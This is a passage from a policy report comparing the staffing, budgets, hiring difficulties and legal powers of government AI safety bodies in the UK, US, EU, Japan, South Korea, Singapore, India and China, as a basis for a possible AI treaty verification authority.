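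The higher ratio is the right one for recurring funding, but it could change considerably in 2027. If AISI's new £120m covers two to four years, its budget would be roughly $128m to $168m a year. That is about five to six times the $27m requested for CAISI, or eight to eleven times the $15m the House committee recommended.

The gap is far wider relative to the size of each government's budget. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850m a year to match the share of its budget that the UK government devotes to AI evaluation. Budget share is a poor guide to how much funding is needed, because testing a model takes about as much work in a large country as in a small one. The number of developers and data centres matters more, and the US would also need the larger authority by that measure.

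Spending per head is much closer. AISI spends about $440,000 a year per staff member at the same exchange rate, compared with $472,000 for each new CAISI post and roughly $450,000 to $510,000 in IFP's model. These budgets are for testing frontier models, including the necessary contracts and computing, and the figures are close enough to help estimate the cost of model audits. They are less useful for estimating the cost of a data centre inspector.

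### Turnover

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after three months. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the Commerce Department then made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent director. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has limited time to hire staff or negotiate access with companies, and candidates from industry may hesitate to apply after Burns's removal.

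CAISI could next lose officials at the level below. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). ABC News later reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Three people would be about a tenth of the staff, but CAISI would lose little if they kept doing the same work from another building. Some observers think being closer to the President could bring it more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Foreign governments would probably share that worry if CAISI were certifying American compliance with a treaty.

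CAISI has also largely stopped publishing, though testing has continued. According to Transformer, the administration halted CAISI's reports on models in June, although NIST's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. The halt makes CAISI's output hard to judge from outside and the publication targets in the 2027 request largely meaningless for now. It may also hurt recruitment, since the freedom to publish is one of the few things government can offer researchers in place of industry pay. FAS observes that many top industry researchers have been seeking university posts, despite much lower salaries, for more freedom in their research.

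Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But CAISI has about 25 technical people, so losing two or three could end its work on a whole category of risk.

### Relevant staff elsewhere in the government

To build a treaty authority, the US could draw on the Bureau of Industry and Security as well as CAISI. The bureau, also part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Its 2026 budget is $235m, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise this to $414.2m. The increase is nearly 18 times CAISI's appropriation. The bureau is the natural choice to keep a register of chips, because it already deals with the firms that sell them and investigates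 smuggling. However, its budget also covers controls on many other technologies, and an export licence does not show where chips sold inside the US end up.

Technical inspectors could come from the Department of Energy's national laboratories. FAS mentions substantial AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, though most of it uses AI for scientific research rather than testing AI models. The department also has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is one reason some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI there. CAISI already leads a taskforce on AI and national security that includes more than ten agencies, among them the defence and energy departments, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026), which cites NIST. But the people on the taskforce have other jobs, and the number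 of agencies doesn't show how much of their time CAISI can use.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley are federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government and which can pay more than the civil service. Another, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130m, or about $186,000 per head. Its AI work is for the military, but its size and budget suggest that the US can maintain a large technical workforce for much less per person than CAISI's new posts would cost. FAS proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a similar centre for AI, starting with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement.

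## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers over AI developers that AISI and CAISI lack. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 to help apply the EU's AI Act. It enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include today's frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. But it has far fewer technical people than AISI, and about half of its staff work in units that do little enforcement.

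### Staff

After Anthropic announced Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

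Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports more exact numbers, which a Commission official gave in late July 2026. The Office had 145 staff in six units, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a combined total of 71 for these two units, one fewer. The safety unit may have lost a few people since Virkkunen's reply, or secondees may have been counted differently.

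Two of the Office's six units, safety and regulation, do most of the enforcement. The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, a figure that probably covers just one of the two units.

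The Office has grown more slowly than planned. In early 2024 the Commission expected it to need about 100 people, including 20 transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, according to Euronews (2024). A year later it had around 85, according to an opinion piece in European Business Review. By September 2025 it had over 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to 160, but in July 2026 it had 145.

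| Date | Total staff | Staff working on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (plan) | about 100 | not given |
| Early 2025 | about 85 | about 30 |
| September 2025 | over 125 | not given |
| July 2026 | 145 | 72 in the two main units |

If most of the safety unit's 38 people are technical, it has at least 20 technical staff. Others work elsewhere in the Office, since the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for it in 2024 alone. A reasonable guess is about 30 in total. They could do 6,000 person-days a year, slightly more than CAISI's 5,000 and less than a third of AISI's upper limit of 20,000.

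### The 38 extra posts

On 30 July 2026 Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Associated Press reported the next day that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people, who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*), but the Commission had not hired them.

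The Commission explained what the posts were for in a financial statement attached to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that it proposed in November 2025. In the statement, which the Council of the European Union has published, the Commission estimates that the Office's new tasks will require 53 full-time equivalent staff. Of these, 15 would come from the Office's existing staff and the other 38 would be recruited.

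These new tasks concern AI systems, meaning products built on models. The amendments make the Office responsible for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Because the 38 people would arrive with this extra work, the staff who supervise models might get little relief. The two kinds of work overlap, though, and the Commission expects tests of a company's models to help it assess that company's products.

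The financial statement budgeted for the new staff from the middle of 2026. But in July, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract jobs to be filled during 2027. These are almost certainly the same posts, so they will stay empty until at least January 2027. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment if the budget falls short.

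In September the member states proposed cutting €55m from the Digital Europe Programme, which would pay for most of the posts (Council of the European Union, *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027*, 2026). They also wanted to hold support spending at its 2026 level, but intended the limit for costs other than salaries. Such a budget could put the money for equipment and travel at greater risk than the posts.

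The 40 jobs are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but the call doesn't specify how many of each the Commission wants. An even split would give the Office ten more technical staff.

### Budget

The AI Office's money comes from several lines of the EU budget, and the Commission publishes no single annual budget for it. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, puts the Office's starting funding at €46.5m, less than half of AISI's first £100m. According to Euronews, the Commission told member states in 2024 that the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 included no additional financing for the Office.

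The financial statement for the Digital Omnibus offers the best evidence of what its staff cost. The 53 posts would cost about €7.7m in 2027:

| Item | Cost in 2027 | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 48 contract staff and national secondees | €4.86m | €101,000 |
| 5 permanent officials | €0.94m | €188,000 |
| Other administrative costs | €1.45m | |
| Operational spending | €0.50m | |
| Total | €7.75m | €146,000 |

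At these rates, the Office's 145 staff would cost between €15m and €27m a year, depending on how many are permanent officials. The 72 people in the two enforcement units would account for €7m to €14m of that. Neither range includes computing or outside testing.

The overall figure of €146,000 per post is about $172,000, assuming $1.18 to the euro, compared with $472,000 for a new post at CAISI. Much of the difference is because CAISI's figure includes research contracts and equipment. But pay and benefits alone are about $200,000 for each new CAISI employee and about $120,000 for an EU contract agent or secondee. A treaty authority that hired on EU terms would be cheap for its size, if it could fill its posts.

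The Office buys some of its testing from outside. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9m tender for technical help in assessing the most serious risks from AI models, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). That is more than the 53 posts would cost in a year. The tender has six lots, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the values of some of them. The lot on cyberattacks is worth €2m. The lot on loss of control over AI systems and the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are worth €1.8m each.

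Contractors on the five lots for particular risks hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, they are also to develop evaluation tools that only the Commission will have, which should make it harder for developers to train their models to pass the evaluations.

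A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group will also assess frontier models for the Office, according to the announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), a member of the group, announced its part in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. It already had a contract with CAISI for the same kind of work. SecureBio's specialists would be useful to a treaty authority in Europe or the United States, but an estimate of the world's available evaluators should count them only once.

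### Why hiring has been slow

Transformer found in 2025 that job advertisements for the Office offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. AISI pays up to £145,000, or about $193,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay, but AI companies offer many times what either body pays. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from industry. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

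Only EU citizens can apply for jobs at the office, and they must know two EU languages. The office also faces informal pressure to balance its staff among the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe has few AI experts and many of them go to the United States or to cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

Hiring takes several months. Applicants for the 2027 jobs had to register with the EU's recruitment office and send the AI Office a separate form. The Commission searches the forms whenever a post becomes vacant, and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. Some candidates have accepted other offers while waiting, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

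Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following September. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems.

The 2027 jobs start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. For a treaty authority, this limit would be a bigger problem than the pay. An employee who has learned how a developer keeps its training records would have to leave after six years at most, unless the Commission could offer a permanent post.

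The Office has still hired some well-qualified people. Its safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND research institute, and others came from Google and AISI. These hires suggest that the Office's legal powers attract some specialists despite the pay.

### Its present workload

Since August the Office has had three main powers over developers of general-purpose models (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can demand technical documents and information about training data. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or take the model off the EU market.

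Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to developers that ignore an information request, give misleading answers or refuse access for an evaluation. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9bn for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Office prefers to start with talks and may use its formal powers if the talks do not settle a matter. Its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers began before August and will continue, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

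Nair (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* that the Office sent formal information requests to over 30 developers on 29 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article uses an outdated figure for the Office's staff, so its other numbers may also be unreliable. But over 30 is plausible, because 27 companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025, and the law also covers companies that refused to sign, such as Meta.

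The safety unit has 38 employees for 30 developers, or 0.8 developers per employee. The table shows how this ratio changes depending on which staff and developers are counted, assuming 200 working days per person. The last row covers only the eight large companies that Soares names in connection with the code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X.

| Staff counted | Developers | Developers per employee | Person-days per developer per year |
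|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit (38) | 30 | 0.8 | about 250 |
| Both enforcement units (72) | 30 | 0.4 | 480 |
| Safety unit (38) | 8 | 0.2 | 950 |

The staff also have a good deal of other work, which these figures do not account for. For the systems it supervises, the Office now also enforces rules on labelling AI-generated content and on banned uses of AI. It receives complaints from the public and reports from whistleblowers. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed, will start to apply in December 2027. The Office will then have to assess some of those systems before they go on sale, though it can delegate this to approved testing bodies.

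Touzet proposes that the Office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The safety unit could then assign several full-time staff to each of the eight large developers, but it would have to leave smaller developers mostly to the regulation unit.

Some people outside the office have called for a much larger staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Filling all 38 new posts would bring the two units to 110 people, including those who work on AI systems.

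### What its powers would save a treaty authority

The Office's legal powers would save a treaty authority the most effort in getting information. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate access with each developer and keep its goodwill. The EU can require developers to hand over documents about how they trained a model. AISI's researchers reportedly do not receive these documents for top models. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office already receives something close to a treaty declaration.

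The Office also has legal staff and procedures for handling cases, which AISI mostly lacks. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the Office got its enforcement powers two years later. A country without such a law might need a similar period before its authority could compel anyone to answer.

The office saves less work once the documents arrive, because staff still have to read them, test the model and confirm that it is the one the developer runs. The threat of a large fine discourages false answers, but someone has to detect them first. The whistleblower channel and interviews with company employees could help. McNeil reports that the Commission can conduct such interviews during investigations.

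The EU's powers also depend on its market. Taking a model off sale there is a serious threat to OpenAI or Google, but would hardly affect a developer that sells nothing in Europe or keeps a dangerous model for its own use. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty authority would need powers over development itself, wherever the developer planned to sell the result.

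### Inspecting hardware

The Office is much less prepared to inspect chips and data centres. The Commission's account of its powers over model developers mentions documents, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, but no site visits. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026), however, lists inspections of companies' premises among the Office's tools. The power to inspect probably comes from the Digital Omnibus, which gives the Office the powers of a product safety authority over the AI systems it supervises. Such authorities can make unannounced visits under EU product law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new powers have applied since 2 August.

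A right to visit a company to check a product is different from a right to count the chips in a data centre. The right to check products would also not apply to the American data centres where developers train many of the models they sell in Europe. The EU would need a new law to create a chip register and allow inspections within its borders, and the treaty would have to provide for inspections abroad.

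None of the Office's six units deals mainly with computing hardware. The call for 2027 seeks "AI infrastructure specialists" who know about AI chips, training clusters and the hardware supply chain, but they are one of ten kinds of technology specialist. If the 40 jobs were split evenly among the four profiles, and the technology jobs evenly among the ten specialisms, the Office would hire one infrastructure specialist. Its cybersecurity experts could help check the security of monitoring devices. The Office also coordinates the development of the EU's network of "AI factories", according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), and might find engineers there who know how large computing centres work.

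### Staff in the member states

National authorities have few technical staff to lend. At least 12 of the 27 member states missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint authorities under the AI Act, according to Nair. The Commission argued for moving some supervision to Brussels partly on the grounds that member states had trouble finding specialists for their own authorities. When enforcement began, the Commission was still urging member states to provide adequate resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

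The Commission's plan for the 53 posts includes five experts on loan from national governments. The Office and the national authorities can also consult the scientific panel, whose 60 members serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). But the panel is only advisory, and if each member gave it ten days a year, they would add the equivalent of three full-time staff. National authorities will need more specialists of their own from December 2027, when they have to enforce the rules on most high-risk systems.

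## The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and China

Japan has published more about its AI safety institute than most governments have about theirs. In April 2026 its Cabinet Office described what the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) could not yet do and how large it should become. Much less is known about the institutes of South Korea, Singapore and India. China spreads the work over many bodies.

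### J-AISI's staff

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, including people who also hold posts elsewhere in IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March. It also puts CAISI's staff at about 60, twice the best estimate. Neither Japanese figure is in full-time equivalents. If half of the 31 people gave J-AISI only half their time, it would have about 23 full-time equivalents.

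Akiko Murakami, the director of the Japan AI Safety Institute, is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company, according to a slide presentation by the institute (2026). This arrangement may be acceptable for a body that writes guidance, but a treaty authority would probably need a full-time head with no company post.

In March J-AISI had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI in industry. Only the technology team's listed tasks included technical verification, and that team also ran surveys, wrote guides and dealt with foreign counterparts. If the teams were about equal in size, J-AISI had roughly ten technical staff, counting the technology and security teams together. They could do at most 2,000 person-days of work a year, and fewer if some are part-time, compared with about 5,000 at CAISI and 6,000 at the EU AI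 Office.

J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization". Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part, and they have different rules for handling information. J-AISI says these differences and its several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The arrangement would be awkward for a treaty authority, which would have to keep developers' secrets and get foreign inspectors to a site within hours.

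### One-off money

J-AISI received ¥380m from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which began in April 2024. That is about £1.9m at the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥200 to the pound, or ¥12m for each of the 31 staff. The money would have paid for little beyond salaries, though other employers may have covered some of those.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 then provided ¥8.8bn to strengthen the institute, 23 times as much. This is about £44m, or two-thirds of what AISI gets in a year. Unlike AISI, J-AISI cannot expect a similar sum the following year, because a supplementary budget is a one-off.

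J-AISI's recurring budget is much harder to find. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) list of AI spending requests for fiscal 2026, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, included a new item for J-AISI and its partners to work on the security of AI agents, under a ¥3.6bn heading. The Cabinet Office's summary of the approved budget, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, has only ¥1.1bn for AI governance across the whole government and does not name J-AISI. About ¥800m of that is for research on generative models under the education ministry and about ¥100m is for studies under Japan's AI Act, which leaves roughly ¥200m for everything else. J-AISI may get more through IPA's general grant, since the summary leaves out AI spending that officials could not separate from other costs.

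In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry to give J-AISI stable yearly grants. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries, which would require a change in the law. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed both proposals as matters to study.

The budget request for fiscal 2027, 内閣府's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), contains a new ¥100.9bn programme, mostly to promote AI built for particular industries. The programme also covers safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI. The request gives no separate sum for this and does not mention J-AISI there, so none of the money can be counted as J-AISI's budget yet.

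In the same request, the Cabinet Office asks for ¥70.8bn in fiscal 2027 to dig up and destroy chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. That is eight times the one-off sum for J-AISI. The comparison suggests that J-AISI's small budget reflects Japan's priorities more than what the country can afford, though destroying old shells has little in common with inspecting data centres.

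### Where the ¥8.8bn goes

The money is for evaluation methods, computing and a dedicated test environment, and for guidelines and checking tools for AI agents. It also covers a study of how to test frontier models before release. Another national institute, AIST, has a contract to research the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Much of the work of strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute will go to companies. According to 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for one programme in the supplementary budget, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, which grants it to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). IPA then hires private contractors. The ministry expects at least one guide, one tool for assessing risks specific to the newest AI systems, three datasets and one evaluation program. It also wants a scheme for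 certifying AI systems. The schedule runs until March 2027.

If J-AISI had the 60 staff it hopes to have by then, ¥8.8bn would come to about £730,000 per person, more than twice what AISI spends. J-AISI would be an extreme case of a large budget with few staff. Contractors can build tools quickly, but J-AISI will still need its own staff to run and update them.

### The government's verdict on its own institute

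The April paper concludes that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment for technical research and so, unlike leading foreign institutes, had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or test models itself.

Japan's national research institutes had expertise in AI safety, but J-AISI had not managed to direct their work and mostly used what they had already produced. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, made datasets for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied them to other countries under its own name. J-AISI had also started hiring companies. NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives harmful answers, and J-AISI released that as its own too.

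J-AISI was not analysing models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, which it said had limited J-AISI to producing guides for companies.

J-AISI gives a more favourable account. It says it developed an evaluation tool and released the source code and test data in September 2025. This is most likely the tool that NEC and others built. Both accounts can be true, since J-AISI may have designed the tests and paid contractors to write the software. The difference matters for a treaty authority because an auditor who suspects that a developer has trained a model to pass a test must be able to change the test within days. A body that buys its software may have to wait for a new contract.

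The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to stress J-AISI's weaknesses. But its examples are specific, and J-AISI agrees that it is short of staff. J-AISI says that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make hiring harder.

### From 30 staff to 60, 100 or 200

Japan's government has set three staffing targets for J-AISI. The first national AI plan, adopted in December 2025, called for doubling the staff immediately, as Asia News Network reported in *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 in fiscal 2028. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, the size of AISI, but the roadmap has no date for reaching that number.

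Growing from 31 to 60 means finding 29 people. The Cabinet Office planned to borrow 13 of them from ministries, though it was still negotiating the number in April:

| Work planned for secondees | People |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics and finance, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Running the institute, including budgets, contracts and personnel | 3 |
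| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Working with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveying how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

At most three or four of these jobs are technical. The secondees would stay only one or two years, so they would often leave soon after learning the work. J-AISI is trying to fill its other posts mainly with researchers and engineers. If it hired 16 of them and three of the secondees were technical, it would have nearly 30 technical staff, about as many as the EU AI Office. With the same proportion, an institute of 100 people would have about 50 technical staff, and one of 200 would have about 100.

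The party committee proposed paying specialists more than civil servants earn, as AISI does. Without higher pay, J-AISI could probably reach 60 staff by borrowing officials, but it would have trouble finding 100 technical people.

### What has changed since April

By July J-AISI had merged its six teams into three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. This suggests testing now has a higher priority. But the July presentation includes no headcount, so it is unclear how close J-AISI is to 60 staff. The presentation highlights six sets of guides, on subjects from attacking AI systems to appointing a chief AI officer, and includes no model test results.

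In July the government also adopted its second national AI plan. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) provides for recruiting more technical experts and building evaluation environments. J-AISI is to test highly capable frontier models for threats to national security and assess how good models are at cyberattacks and defence. These tests are much closer to the work of AISI and CAISI than writing guides is. But the plan's instructions for strengthening J-AISI do not include a staffing number.

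J-AISI signed a cooperation agreement with the frontier developer Anthropic in October 2025. It covers sharing information on evaluations and developing tools and benchmarks for measuring what models can do. The party committee hopes that developers around the world will eventually ask J-AISI to test their models before release.

Some new testing capacity is being developed outside J-AISI. In October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a J-AISI partner, announced a project with Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet. Starting next fiscal year, they want to run a system that continually tests generative AI with borderline questions, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). If J-AISI can use the system, ten testers could examine many more models, although they would be evaluating the models and not verifying compliance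 with a treaty.

### Powers to go with the staff

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is not a regulator and cannot issue fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. Japan's AI Act lets the government investigate how companies develop and use AI, but some companies have refused to cooperate.

On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group outlined a stronger law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Companies that provide highly capable AI would have to report serious harm and guard against misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The government could demand information, issue orders and penalize companies that did not comply. The law would give J-AISI a larger role, but the outline does not specify that role, the size of the penalties, the capability threshold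 or the date of a bill.

Such a law would give Japan part of the legal basis for a treaty authority. It would cover foreign providers if enough people in Japan used their services. But the working group rejects regulating AI development itself, so a company that trained a frontier model in Japan and kept it for internal use would probably escape the rules. The EU's rules have a similar gap.

Companies disagreed about the changes at a hearing a week earlier. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for frontier developers and asked for a system in which one evaluation and one report would count in every country. Google opposed duties that apply before release and wanted any incident reporting limited mainly to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Anthropic's proposal would spare small institutes like J-AISI much repeated testing. For this to work under a treaty, each government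 would have to trust the others' tests, including those of the countries where the developers are based.

None of J-AISI's teams or plans involve inspecting chips or data centres. The economy ministry is more likely to have people who could do this, since it promotes domestic chip production and helps decide where data centres go. Like the UK, Japan might therefore need to combine model testers from one body with hardware engineers from another.

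### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. Its researchers work for the laboratory rather than a ministry, so the institute can hire scientists more easily and draw on ETRI staff in related fields. Press reports at its launch gave a planned staff of about 30. Its current staff size and budget are unknown.

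The South Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers, engineers and others from both countries (春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean institute presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming systems that handle images or sound as well as text, so it has at least enough technical staff to exchange methods with Japan. If the delegations were equal, South Korea sent 15 people, but some of them may have come from outside the institute, so this is only a hint of its size.

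In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The government had announced S$50m for the centre in 2022. Spread over five years, that would be S$10m a year, or about US$7.7m at S$1.30 to the dollar, not far below CAISI's US$10m. However, the centre also studies privacy and other kinds of digital trust, and the share for AI testing and the number of testers are unknown.

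The Japanese Cabinet Office groups both countries with Canada as places that rely on open-source tools and the research community to put AI safety into practice. This approach can produce good tests cheaply. Singapore's institute has published detailed reports on joint exercises by several countries' institutes, including one on testing models in different languages. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, runs a red-teaming challenge in which J-AISI has taken part.

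University researchers would be harder to use in a treaty authority than government employees. They normally want to publish, but a treaty auditor would have to keep most findings confidential. Many also depend on fixed-term grants. Singapore and South Korea could borrow the researchers for difficult tests, but would need staff on duty for routine audits and inspectors' visits.

### India

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub with "spokes" at universities and other research institutions. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Most of the researchers stay at their own institutions and receive funding for specific projects. The number who test models is unknown.

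The mission's budget for safe and trusted AI is a useful upper limit on the institute's own budget. When the Indian cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it allocated ₹204.6m to this work out of a total of about ₹103.7bn, or 0.2 per cent. Spread over five years, that is about ₹41m a year, or roughly US$480,000 at ₹85 to the dollar. CAISI expects to spend about that much on a single new post. Salaries are much lower in India, but the money also has to cover projects on problems such as bias and deepfakes, which have little to do with a treaty on frontier models.

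Escort officers from India's chemical weapons authority could also receive inspectors under an AI treaty, with engineers advising them. But most of the technical staff would have to come from universities and companies or be newly hired.

### China

China has no single body like AISI. The nearest equivalent in diplomacy is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the AI summit in Paris. This network of universities, research institutes and state-backed laboratories represents Chinese AI safety work internationally. Its members, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, keep their own staff and do the technical work, so adding the association's staff to theirs could count the same people twice.

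The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for Chinese models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI and has tested models for dangerous abilities, including in cyberattacks and biology. This is the Chinese work closest to AISI's. Beijing has a separate institute for AI safety and governance.

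The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has powers that AISI lacks. Since 2023 companies have had to assess the security of many public generative AI services and register them with the authorities. Much of this testing checks whether a model's answers break Chinese content rules. Officials who handle registrations know how to collect documents and require developers to correct faults, which would be useful under a treaty, but they may have less experience measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

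The total number of technical testers in these bodies is unknown. Counting all the laboratories' staff would greatly overstate it, because the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories also build models, and people may move between building and testing. This overlap would also be a problem for verification, because a laboratory that develops advanced models should not certify China's compliance, although its researchers may be the best people to test those models.

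Under a treaty, China could name a ministry or the internet regulator as its national authority and have the laboratories supply testers. Other countries would still not know how many qualified people were available to it.

J-AISI lists ten members of the international network of AI institutes, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China and India are also missing from this list, although India hosted a meeting of the network during its AI summit in February 2026. Members have practised testing the same models together and comparing their results. Chinese and Indian testers would need similar experience with foreign counterparts before other states could easily rely on their audits.

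### The five countries compared

| Country and body | Money | Staff | Technical staff | Main employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: J-AISI | ¥380m, then ¥8.8bn, both one-off (official); recurring budget unknown | 31 in April 2026, including shared posts (official) | Unknown; about 10 by the estimate above | IPA, with staff shared with RIKEN and secondees from ministries |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Unknown | About 30 planned at launch (reported); current number unknown | Unknown | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory |
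| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50m for the whole centre over several years (official); AI testing share unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nanyang Technological University |
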